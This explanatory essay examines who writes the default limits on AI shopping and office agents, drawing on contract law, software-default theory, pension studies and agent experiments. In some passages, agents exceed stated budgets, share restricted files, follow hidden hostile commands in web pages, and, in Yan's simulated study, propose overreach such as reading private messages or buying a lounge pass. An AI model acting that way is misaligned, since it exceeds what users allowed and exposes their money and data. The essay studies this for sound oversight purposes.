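# Who sets the limits on AI agents when users accept the defaults

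## What an agent's limits are made of, and who can write them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to act for a person or a firm, for example by sending a message or making a payment. The language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and excludes models that only produce text.

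A guardrail is any limit on what an agent may do, whether it comes from the model's training, written instructions or other software. A policy is a set of rules that determines whether each action the agent proposes runs, is blocked or goes to a person. A default is the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. A user who accepts the defaults therefore has an agent that runs on rules other people wrote. Trusting the agent then means trusting whoever chose those limits, supplied the facts they depend on and runs the software that applies them. The central questions about agents that run on defaults are whether these parties deserve that trust and who is responsible when a limit proves wrong.

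In a hypothetical case, a user's laptop has broken, and she opens the app of a cashback site that offers its customers a shopping agent. A software company built the agent using a language model that another company trained. She connects her payment card, accepts every preset and asks the agent to replace the laptop for up to $800. One preset lets the agent spend up to $1,000 on a purchase without asking her, and another allows it to buy only from shops on a list of trusted sellers.

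Her request is a delegation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegation from splitting a job into parts because it also hands over authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. They also sort tasks by how easy they are to undo. A drafted email is harmless until it is sent, but a sent email or an executed trade is hard to take back and calls for tighter control. A laptop order falls in between, depending on the shop's returns policy.

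### Six parties that limit the agent before the user speaks

The model developer sets the first limits, before any product exists. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, its account of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor product developers can override, and a larger set of defaults. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models ranks safety, ethics and the company's guidelines above helpfulness to the businesses and people who use them. Anyone can read these documents, but users cannot change the hard rules or learn from the text how reliably the trained model follows them.

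They also have little bearing on the purchase of a laptop. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions a delegate carries out without scrutiny. In current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of that zone. An ordinary purchase falls well within it, even if the laptop is a bad buy.

The product provider, here the software company, decides which tools the agent has, what its standing instructions contain, which settings the user gets and what their defaults are. Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level policies, which are the same for everyone, from user-level policies, which differ from person to person. Their example is a product-level rule that blocks passport details from going to any website except recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who wants to book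 through a specialist agency and too lax for one who never wants to share a passport. Users can adjust only what the provider allows. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's agent mode in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that it controls.

A settings screen shows only part of the policy that governs an agent. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a proposal for how firms should write down what an agent may do, spreads the policy across prompts, data formats, rule-checking software and monitors, so there may be no single page for a user to read. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students working with a general-purpose agent, identifies what is missing as an interface where people can state and inspect their agent's policy.

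The cashback site is the deployer, the business that offers the agent to its customers. It can add its own instructions, which, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), can override some instructions lower in the chain of command but never the developer's foundational rules. Here, the site chose the list of trusted sellers. The user may see that the list exists without learning how a shop gets onto it. Consumer products do give users style settings and preset personas, but these mostly sit at the bottom of the hierarchy.

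Tool suppliers provide the services that the agent calls, such as the shop's search page and checkout. A shop can cap quantities, demand a login or turn agents away. *Delegation Rights* (2026) acknowledges that platforms own their servers and payment systems, but proposes a right for users to send an agent anyway, provided that the agent stays within the user's own account rights and meets a certification standard. Services that admit agents often use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without her password. She sees a consent screen with a list of permissions, called scopes, which the supplier wrote and she can accept or refuse. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that these scopes only record her consent, and that the server holding the resource still decides whether to grant access.

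The bank and the card network can decline a charge even if the agent's software has approved it. Cardholders can usually see their credit limit, and many can lower a spending limit or freeze the card in the bank's app, but they can't see the scoring that flags a payment as suspicious. Some newer payment designs also require a mandate, a recorded and often signed statement of what the agent may buy.

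The legislator is the last to set limits, through public rules that no single user can change. The European Union's AI Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. It is doubtful how far such duties apply to a single purchase. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores how strongly six regulatory regimes govern each of eight layers of an AI system, with zero meaning not at all. The source data and model layers average 2.3 each, and the action layer averages 0.8. These scores are the paper's own judgements, but they reflect a specific finding that none of the six regimes contains a duty to authorise each action. The paper also finds a gap in the AI Act when an agent chains together systems from several providers, because no one is the "provider" of the whole chain in the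 Act's sense.

### One purchase, step by step

The user's request goes first to the agent's coordinating software, which *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a wrapper around the language model. The wrapper passes the request to the model with some context. The model returns text and instructions for tools, which the wrapper must approve before it calls any tool. In the paper's example, the model finds a laptop listed at $779 and proposes to order it. Delivery and tax bring the total to $825.

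The policy is applied next, using outside information called data feeds. The shop supplies the final price for the $1,000 rule. The cashback site supplies the current list for the rule on sellers, which it compiles from a ratings company's scores. The order passes both rules and goes to the checkout, the bank runs its own checks, and the payment clears. A total of $1,040 would have required runtime approval from the user, and the order would have been stopped if the shop had not been on the list. Users can also decide such cases in advance with standing rules (allow, ask or never), though participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mostly chose "ask", which returned the decision to them at runtime.

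An agent may break a limit because it lacks the data needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an office assistant asked to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. It shares all three files, including a staffing plan that the personnel department had put there. Nothing in the plan's name or the folder listing marks it as restricted. The request is legitimate and the assistant carries it out correctly, but the information that makes sharing the plan a violation is in a system the model cannot access.

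Wu and Gong built a checker, Sentinel, that stores such facts in a map of people, documents and projects, along with their restrictions. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a temporary copy of the map and tests the result against seven rules. If every rule holds, the action may run. Sentinel blocks the action if it breaks a strict rule, and refers the decision to the user if it breaks a softer rule or if the map lacks the information to test a rule.

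Ibrahim and Li want a faithful log of every event relevant to authorisation, because no one can prevent all misuse by agents whose behaviour is not fixed beforehand. For the laptop order, a useful log would show which rules the software checked, what price and seller list it used, and whether anyone approved the purchase.

### Four questions about a single rule

People often ask who "controls" an agent, which runs four separate questions together: who wrote a rule, who supplied its data, who enforces it, and who pays if it fails. The person or organisation that chose a rule's content is its policy author. The enforcement point is the place where the rule meets an action before the action takes effect, such as the bank's server. In the laptop purchase the answers come apart like this:

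| Limit | Policy author | Source of its data | Enforced by | First to lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend up to $800 | User | Shop | The model, if it follows the request | User |
| No approval needed up to $1,000 | Product provider | Shop | The agent's software | User |
| Trusted sellers only | Deployer | Ratings company | The agent's software | User |
| Decline suspicious charges | Bank | Bank and card network | The bank's server | User, until a dispute settles it |

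Suppose the laptop never arrives because the seller is a fraud whose score was out of date. The rule was sensible and the software applied it exactly, so the fault lies with the supplier of the score, a company the user has never heard of. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes the general point that different failures trace back to different owners, and that good work by one may not make up for carelessness by another. Careful training, for instance, may not make an agent safe if a deployment team has given it overly broad permissions.

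The last column has the same entry in every row because the charge lands on her card. Contracts and law determine whether she ultimately bears the loss. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues that once a user agrees to the terms, she becomes responsible for safe use, and the provider unavoidably remains responsible only for serious bugs. *Regulating AI Agents* warns about such arrangements, noting that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management to end users, and that this works badly when the people responsible have no practical control.

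### Limits in instructions and limits in software

The user's own $800 limit had no effect on this purchase. It existed only as words in her request, which the model read and perhaps compared with the list price. This is an instructed limit, which holds only if the model follows it. An enforced limit is built into other software, which can stop the action whatever the model produces. Michael and Roesner's classification of enforcement starts with "best-effort compliance" by the agent, followed by a second AI model that reviews actions, ordinary code that checks them, and the user's own decision.

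Agents usually, but not always, keep to a spending limit stated in the request. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave shopping tasks in a simulated store to 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning. When the request stated a maximum, 85% of the proposed baskets met it. Some of the failures may be bad arithmetic, because the agents had to combine several items, choose among coupons and account for delivery fees, which is harder than buying one laptop. Whatever the cause, a user whose card was connected would overspend. When the request gave an approximate budget ("around" a sum), only 49% of baskets fell within the intended range, and most of the others cost too little.

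Wu and Gong tested limits set by instructions on office tasks. Without any stated policy, five models committed violations in 95.3% of the risky cases. With the organisation's rules in the prompt, the figure fell to 40.7%, ranging from 25% for one model to 85% for another. The lower figure doesn't cleanly measure disobedience, because the models still lacked facts such as which file was restricted, and the basic prompt urged them to get things done without unnecessary questions. Sentinel, which had all the facts, classified 93% of the models' runs correctly. This result is close to a best case, because Sentinel's developers also built the test and gave it a complete map.

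An agent's earlier behaviour can also weaken an instruction. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that small models release restricted information more often after correctly releasing something similar. Web pages and documents can also contain hidden hostile commands, and Ibrahim and Li judge that guardrails in the prompt alone cannot reliably stop an agent with powerful tools from following them.

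Software can still enforce the wrong thing. *Token Budgets* (2026) examines caps on what agents spend on calls to language models. Three common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limit the number of calls, which does not cap the cost in dollars. A simple dollar cap based on a rough cost estimate let spending reach 168% of the limit on one service, while a stricter cap based on the full size of each request never let spending exceed the limit.

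The $1,000 preset has a similar flaw for the user, because it allows an $825 order even when it is perfectly enforced. Her own $800 limit would bind only if software turned her sentence into a setting and someone decided whether the $800 includes delivery and tax. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for the first step, which translates plain-language permissions into access settings that others can audit.

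## Theories of why defaults matter and who is responsible for them

The laptop buyer never chose the $1,000 limit on her agent's purchases. It applied because she didn't replace it, and default rules like this are much older than AI agents. Courts have long supplied terms that contracts leave out, and engineers have long had to decide what a machine does without instructions. Theories from law and engineering, along with later work in economics and philosophy, explain why a default can govern so much of what happens to users who never chose it, which default a well-meaning author would pick, and why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a bad one.

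### Gap-filling rules in contract law

No contract covers everything that can happen. When a dispute is about something the parties left out, a court fills the gap with a default rule, which the parties could have replaced with their own term. For example, American sales law supplies a reasonable price if the buyer and seller didn't name one.

A common view is that courts should fill a gap in a contract with the term most parties would have agreed on if they had discussed it. This majoritarian default spares the most people the trouble of writing the term themselves. For a shopping agent, it would be the spending cap most users would pick.

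In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a rule that at least one party does not want. The party that dislikes the rule has to raise the subject to escape it, which reveals what it knows. In their view, the right default depends on why the contract has a gap. Sometimes drafting a term costs more than it is worth, and a majoritarian default, the rule most parties would want, works well. But sometimes one party stays silent on purpose, because sharing what it knows would make the deal more valuable overall but reduce its own share.

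Under sales law, a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but it will refuse to enforce a contract that omits the quantity, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. People who sign a contract want to trade something, so this rule pushes them to write down the quantity, which they can settle much more easily than a court could years later.

*Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case, shows how a penalty default can lead people to disclose information. A mill's crankshaft broke, and a carrier delivered it late to the engineers making a replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, which the carrier had no reason to foresee. Under this rule, a miller with a lot to lose must tell the carrier in advance if he wants those losses covered, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers had to pay for every loss,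 the miller could keep quiet and pay the same price as everyone else.

With a shopping agent, the provider is the better-informed party because it can learn how often the agent buys the wrong thing and how much earlier users lost. A penalty default against the provider would set the spending cap at zero, so the agent could buy nothing until the user named a sum. A provider that earns money from purchases would then have to raise the issue of limits with users.

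A penalty default might still bring up the subject of limits without explaining much. *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (Willis, 2014) examines this problem in online tracking, where a "don't track me" default would seem to force companies to make their case to the public. Willis expects people to leave such a default too readily, which she calls being too "slippery", and expects a "track me" default to be too sticky. She does not expect either to produce well-informed consumers. A spending cap of zero would be slippery if the first screen had a large button marked "Allow up to $1,000 and continue". Most users would press it and learn nothing about the risks. A penalty default can inform users only if someone other than the provider controls how they leave it, for instance by requiring them to type in an amount.

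### Software defaults as a form of regulation

A software company sets defaults in advance for all its users, and its program applies them without a court, whereas a court fills a gap in a contract for two parties after a dispute. In *Setting Software Defaults*, Kesan and Shah (2013) treat these defaults as a form of regulation and examine how developers should set them. Like contract lawyers, they start from what users would have wanted, but they make two exceptions. When users lack the knowledge to change an important setting, they favour penalty defaults against the developer. They also depart from what users would have wanted when a setting harms other people.

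A factory setting can act as a form of regulation, even though users can change it and nobody punishes them if they do. Many people never change the settings on their home wireless router, even after being advised to, and someone who doesn't know that a setting exists is in much the same position as someone who isn't allowed to change it. The manufacturer therefore decides how secure many home networks are, without any of the procedures a legislature would have to follow.

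James Grimmelmann's *Regulation by Software* (2005) describes how rules in software differ from other rules. They are rigid, because a program applies a fixed test where a judge could consider what is reasonable. They can be opaque, because people may have no way to find out exactly what is forbidden. People cannot ignore them and can at most try to undo the result. They are also fragile, because hackers can turn them to other uses and their unintended effects escape human review when they run automatically.

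The trusted-seller list in the laptop purchase fits this description well. It is opaque to the buyer and gives her no chance to argue that an unlisted shop is obviously honest, and an out-of-date score affects every customer's orders until somebody notices. An instructed limit is closer to a vague standard because the model has to interpret it, but it can be just as opaque to the user as a rule in code.

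Whoever writes the rules must also decide what happens in cases that no rule covers. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard answer in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a survey of computer security. Under their principle of "fail-safe defaults", now better known as deny by default, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Designers of a large system will overlook some cases, and refusal is the safer outcome for those. Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that a legitimate user soon complains if a designer forgets to grant a permission, but nobody may notice in normal use if a designer forgets to forbid something.

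A list of trusted sellers follows this principle, and a list of known frauds would reverse it. If the cashback site leaves an honest shop off its trusted list, the order fails and the customer finds out at once. But a payment to a fraudulent seller missing from a fraud list would go through, and the customer would find out weeks later or never.

Deny by default can block actions that users want, and Saltzer and Schroeder were aware of this problem. Another of their principles is that protection must be easy to use, so that people routinely apply it correctly. An agent that stops at every unlisted action may drive its user to approve everything without reading. Deny by default also doesn't settle how broad a permission should be. A single permission to connect an email account might let an agent read, send and delete messages. A $1,000 spending cap and a $50 cap are both explicit permissions,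 so both are compatible with deny by default. Choosing between them requires some account of what users want and how much being stuck with the wrong setting would harm them.

### The default that costs users least

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, examines how defaults affect enrolment in American workplace pensions known as 401(k) plans. An employer can enrol new workers automatically, leave them out until they ask to join, or require them to choose. The economists call the required choice an "active decision". At the company they studied, it raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with leaving workers out by default.

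Their model gives each worker a best savings rate, *s*, while the employer sets a default rate, *d*. As long as the worker stays at the default, she loses *L* = *κ*(*s* − *d*)² in each period, where *κ* sets the scale. The loss grows with the square of the gap, so a default twice as far from her best rate costs her four times as much. Changing the rate takes effort, and the cost of that effort, *c*, varies from one period to the next, since a form is less trouble on a quiet day. She makes the change in the first period in which *c* falls below a cutoff, *c\**. If *p* is the chance of this happening in any one period, her total expected loss, *φ*, satisfies

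*φ* = *p* × E(*c* | *c* < *c\**) + (1 − *p*) × (*L* + *φ*)

The first term is the case where she acts now, and E(*c* | *c* < *c\**) is the average effort when she does. In the other case she bears the loss *L* and faces the same decision again. Solving the equation for *φ* gives

*φ* = E(*c* | *c* < *c\**) + *L* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

She waits (1 − *p*)/*p* periods on average, so her total loss is the effort she eventually makes plus what she loses by waiting.

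Some delay is sensible, because an easier moment may come along. But people who give too much weight to the present keep putting the task off. The model represents this tendency with a factor, *β*, which is below 1 for such people and reduces the weight they give to everything after today. Oddly, the model implies that a procrastinator may do worse under a mediocre default than under a terrible one, because the terrible one would have made her act immediately.

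The employer in the model wants to minimise the total loss but cannot see each worker's best rate. If workers have similar needs and procrastinate little, the employer should set the default in the middle of the range. If their needs vary widely and they procrastinate a lot, it should make them choose. When needs vary but procrastination is mild, the best default is towards one end, so that the people it suits least opt out quickly. Carroll and colleagues add that the case for a default is stronger when people don't understand the decision, because they may choose badly if forced to choose.

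An invented example with spending caps, which leaves out the waiting and has users decide once, shows how this works for agents. A hundred people use the same shopping agent, and each wants one of three caps. Users miss purchases they want if the cap is too low and risk unwanted ones if it is too high. The table gives each user's loss in points.

| Number of users | Cap they want | Loss at $50 | Loss at $200 | Loss at $1,000 |
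|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $50 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| 30 | $200 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | $1,000 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

A user loses 9 points by finding and changing the setting, so an attentive user changes it only if she would lose more than 9 by keeping the default. With a default of $50, the 60 users who want that cap lose nothing. The 30 who want $200 keep the default and lose 4 points each, or 120 together. The 10 who want $1,000 would lose 12 each by keeping it, so they change it and lose 9 each instead, or 90 together. The total loss is 210 points. The same steps give the other totals.

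| Starting point | Users who change it | Total cost with attentive users | Total cost if nobody ever changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | 210 | 240 |
| $200 | 0 | 440 | 440 |
| $1,000 | 90 | 810 | 1,500 |
| Everyone must choose | – | 900 | 900 |

The $50 default leads to a far smaller loss than forced choice, even if nobody ever looks at the setting. If all users are attentive, every default does better than forced choice, because no user loses more than the 9 points she would lose under forced choice. But if nobody changes the $1,000 default, it leads to a loss of 1,500 points, and forced choice is clearly better. If the inattentive users are spread evenly over the three groups, the $1,000 default becomes worse than forced choice once about 13% of users never look at the setting.

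Forced choice can also go wrong, because users may pick the wrong cap. The total of 900 assumes that none do. If half of the users who want $50 chose $200 by mistake, the total would rise to 1,080.

The $200 row shows that a default can serve users poorly even when few people change it. Nobody changes the $200 cap because no user would gain enough to justify the effort, yet it costs users more than twice as much as the $50 cap. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point against Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who had suggested that a good default minimises the number of people who opt out.

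### When the author of the default profits from it

Carroll and colleagues call the employer in the pension model a "benign" planner, one that cares only about the workers' welfare. A provider that earns a fee on each purchase also has an interest in how much users spend. Suppose it takes 1% of everything its agent spends, every user's agent spends up to the cap, and nobody changes the setting. The provider then earns $50 from the $50 default, $200 from the $200 default and $1,000 from the $1,000 default, so it would prefer the $1,000 default, which costs users the most.

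With attentive users, the three defaults bring in $145, $200 and $190. The provider now does best with $200, because 90 users would leave the $1,000 cap, 60 of them for the $50 one. Inattention therefore makes the highest cap both so profitable for the provider and so costly to users. Whether or not users are attentive, the provider does not prefer the $50 default, which costs users least.

The assumption that agents spend up to the cap exaggerates the conflict, because many users would buy the same things under any of these limits. A provider also loses money when purchases go wrong, through refunds, complaints and customers who leave. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, argue that agents users trust will win more business. They also observe that companies often reduce users' interests to stand-ins such as engagement, task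 completion or conversion (the share of visits that end in a purchase). Their article is a commentary and presents no measurements of this, but the mechanism is plausible. On a conversion chart, a low cap that stops an unwanted purchase looks the same as a fault that stops a wanted one. A team trying to increase conversion could therefore raise the cap without intending to exploit inattentive users.

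A default can also suit both the provider and the user while harming others. *Delegation Rights* models a user, an agent provider and a platform. The three cannot write a contract that covers every future event, so the party that controls access gains bargaining power. In the model, if users have an unconditional right to send agents, the provider invests too little in safety, because part of the damage from a careless agent falls on the platform and other people. A loose default could also shift damage onto others, for example by letting an agent flood a shop with orders that it later cancels.

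One theory in contract law would favour the provider on some of these questions. *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) explores filling gaps in contracts with terms that favour the party with more bargaining power. The theory concerns terms such as price, which mostly divide the gains from a deal, so no single term is the most efficient. A court that wants to imitate the bargain the parties would have struck must then consider their relative bargaining power. This reasoning might apply to the provider's 1% fee. It works less well for the spending cap, because the choice of cap changes the total cost to users as well as who gets the money. In the example, moving the default from $1,000 to $50 saves attentive users 600 points, much more than the provider could plausibly lose in fees if a point is worth roughly a dollar.

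The law can also address the conflict directly by imposing a duty of loyalty, which would require the provider to put the user's interests first.

### Whether the freedom to change a setting is enough

Defenders of defaults often argue that a user who dislikes a setting can change it. Sunstein and Thaler coined the term "libertarian paternalism" in 2003 for policies that influence people's behaviour without restricting their choices. On this view, someone has to choose a starting point, and a default leaves every option open. Forcing people to choose can be a greater imposition, because it takes up the time of those who would gladly leave the decision to someone else and makes them decide about things they may not understand.

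These are good arguments for having defaults, but they do not justify every default. With a cap of $200, the 60 users who want $50 are free to change it, but each would lose 9 points by doing so and gain only 6. If they all keep the default, they lose 360 points together. Other users will not know that the setting exists. Users can also change only what the provider shows them, and some products leave out important permissions, as Michael and Roesner found with the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The freedom to change a default is worth more when changing it is easy and users know what the default is.

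Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect that agents acting for users could make it easier to switch between services and make people less dependent on the defaults of online platforms. If agents reduced the loss from changing the cap from 9 points to 1, attentive users would lose 40, 70 and 90 points under the three defaults, against 100 under forced choice, and it would matter much less who had set the defaults. An agent that knew its user's preferences could go through the privacy settings of every shop where she has an account. But she would then depend on the agent's own defaults, which its provider chose. Pattison and colleagues are describing agents that faithfully serve their users, and a provider with a stake in the settings might not build one.

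### Responsibility when many people contributed

Even if everyone agrees that a default was bad, it may be hard to say who should answer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined this difficulty in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). We usually blame people for harm if their actions caused it and they were at fault, for example through carelessness. When a large organisation builds a computer system, many people each contribute a little, and it may be impossible to find one person who meets both conditions. Nissenbaum calls this "the problem of many hands", a phrase she takes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who applied it to government officials.

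Her main example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. The programmers had made errors, and the designers had relied on software for safety checks that hardware performed in earlier models. The operators saw cryptic error messages, and the manufacturer was slow to accept that its machine was at fault.

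Nissenbaum describes other obstacles to accountability. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it had made a decision, and software companies claim the rights of owners while disclaiming responsibility for harm in their licences. People are probably more tempted to blame an AI agent, because it can write a fluent explanation for a mistake such as buying the wrong item.

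In the case of the fraudulent laptop seller, even the ratings company might have a reasonable defence if it updated its scores every month, as its contract required. That would still not explain why a weeks-old score was enough to authorise an $825 purchase. A monthly update, a list and a high cap together allowed it, and perhaps no one ever considered the three in combination.

Defaults add the user to the "many hands" that share responsibility for what an agent does. The provider can point out that the user was free to change the setting, and she can answer that she neither wrote it nor knew what it would allow. Her acceptance of the default is weak evidence of fault. In the spending-cap example, careful users leave the $200 cap in place even when it is wrong for them, so keeping it does not show that a user was careless or agreed with the rule.

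Nissenbaum holds that several people can each be responsible for the same harm, so sharing responsibility does not remove it. She also distinguishes accountability, which means having to answer for what one did, from liability, which means having to compensate the victim. An insurer can pay a victim in full without anyone explaining what went wrong. Her remedies include clearer standards of care for people who build software, and strict liability for some kinds of software, which would make producers pay for harm without proof of fault. A different approach assigns the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

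It should be easier to establish who is accountable for a default than for most of the decisions behind the Therac-25, because a default is a definite choice that someone makes before any harm occurs. A provider can record who set the cap at $1,000, what evidence about users supported it, and how it affected the company's revenue. When a purchase goes wrong, the person who set the cap can then be asked why it was so high.

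## Experiments on defaults and on rules that users write

The harm from a badly chosen default spending cap depends on how many users keep the default. Researchers have measured how often people keep presets in pensions, shopping and other fields. Experiments with AI agents are much newer, and the most detailed one tested what happens when users have to write the rules themselves, rather than how often they keep presets.

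### How often people keep a preset

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) pension plan on 1 April 1998. Employees who joined before that date had to enrol themselves, choose a contribution rate and pick investments. The company enrolled later recruits automatically unless they declined. It set their contribution at 3% of pay and put the money in a low-risk money market fund. This is a natural experiment because the date of hire, rather than a researcher, determined which rule applied to each employee.

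Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% of the earlier recruits and 86% of the later ones had joined the plan. The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, which could have explained some of the rise. Madrian and Shea checked this by comparing two groups of earlier recruits, only one of which had to wait the full year. After 15 to 27 months, participation was 48.7% in the group that waited and 49.4% in the other, so the waiting period seems to have mattered little.

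The contribution rate is a closer parallel to a spending cap, because someone else picked the number. Of the participants the company enrolled automatically, 76% contributed exactly 3%. Only 11% of the earlier participants had chosen that rate at the same stage. The average rate among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4%.

Some of that fall is harmless, since it comes from people who would otherwise have saved nothing. Madrian and Shea estimated how much. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 48.5 percentage points, and 4.4% of the earlier recruits had chosen 3%. If the default had affected only people who would not have joined, about 52.9% of the later recruits would have been at 3%. The actual figure was 65.1%. The remaining 12.2 points are people who would probably have joined anyway and chosen another rate, about a third of those who would have joined without the default.

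Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice from the company. The second explanation matters for agents because a user may take a preset cap of $1,000 as a sign that the provider considers that amount safe.

The effect of a default can last for years. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *For Better or for Worse*, found that half of automatically enrolled participants still had the default rate and the default fund after three years. In their sample, the gain from higher participation roughly offset the loss from low contributions on average, but far fewer people ended up with no savings.

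### When defaults have little effect

Pension plans are an unusually strong case. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out version of a decision, where the option applies unless people reject it, with an opt-in version, where they have to ask for it. The measure of the effect was

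*d* = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) / standard deviation

The pooled value was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). When the outcome was a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points on average.

The results varied widely around the average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 cases, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. The *I*² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was about 98%. Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked for signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Their test suggested, if anything, that some large effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

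Defaults worked better in consumer decisions and worse in environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the preset as a recommendation or as the status quo. These factors explain only part of the variation, so they aren't enough to predict how well a particular default will work.

Time to think may also matter. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) studied defaults that automatically commit people to a desired action, such as a donation. Across its four main experiments, these defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and very little or none when they took longer.

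Applying these results to AI agents requires an inference, because Jachimowicz and colleagues finished their search in May 2017, before agents built on language models existed, and the agent studies below did not randomly assign people to different presets. There are reasons to expect defaults to have strong effects on agent users. People often install an agent to save time, so they are likely to hurry through its settings, and shopping is a consumer decision. But the effects may not last as long as they do with pensions, because an unwanted purchase shows up on the next card statement and may prompt the user to change the settings, whereas a poor pension rate can go unnoticed for decades.

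Agent presets also differ from pension defaults in how far they determine the outcome. An employee who keeps the 3% rate saves 3%, but when a user keeps a preset of "ask before spending", what the agent buys still depends on how she answers each time. Researchers therefore have to observe her answers to learn whether such a setting protects her.

### A simulated day with an overeager assistant

Ting Yan's August 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a final sample of 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards.

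The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task the user had assigned. For example, the assistant offered to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

Yan compared three ways of handling permission. One group approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group had an automated reviewer, a separate model that decides whether an action may go ahead or the user must be asked. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The screen preselected nothing, so everyone in this group had to choose. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell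 outside the categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the group with an automated reviewer. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions, so the stricter groups were not simply refusing everything. Writing rules reduced interruptions, but the estimate of time saved was too uncertain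 to count as a finding.

The participants' rules let few overreach actions run without asking. Of the 245 overreach actions that the 35 participants faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66. In total, 148 overreach actions ran, and participants had approved 133 of them by hand.

Approval rates were higher in this group for every one of the seven actions:

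| Overreach action | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules, where the rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
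| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already decided the request, which makes the comparison uneven. People who choose "never" for private information would probably have refused those requests anyway, so leaving them out raises the approval rate. But this can't explain the whole gap. When all 245 overreach actions are counted, including those that a rule blocked, people in this group still approved 54% by hand, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. If they had approved requests at the same rate as that group, their rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly as much as was blocked in that group.

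Yan's experiment can't show why the people who wrote rules approved more. Perhaps they assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check. They may also have judged each request less strictly because there were fewer. Testing these guesses would require an experiment that changed one feature at a time.

The 53.9% figure for the automated reviewer measures participants' judgement when the reviewer misses no overreach. Yan used a language model to generate the reviewer's decisions before the study, and the reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three required ones. A participant had therefore approved every overreach action that ran in that group. A reviewer that let some overreach through would protect people less well.

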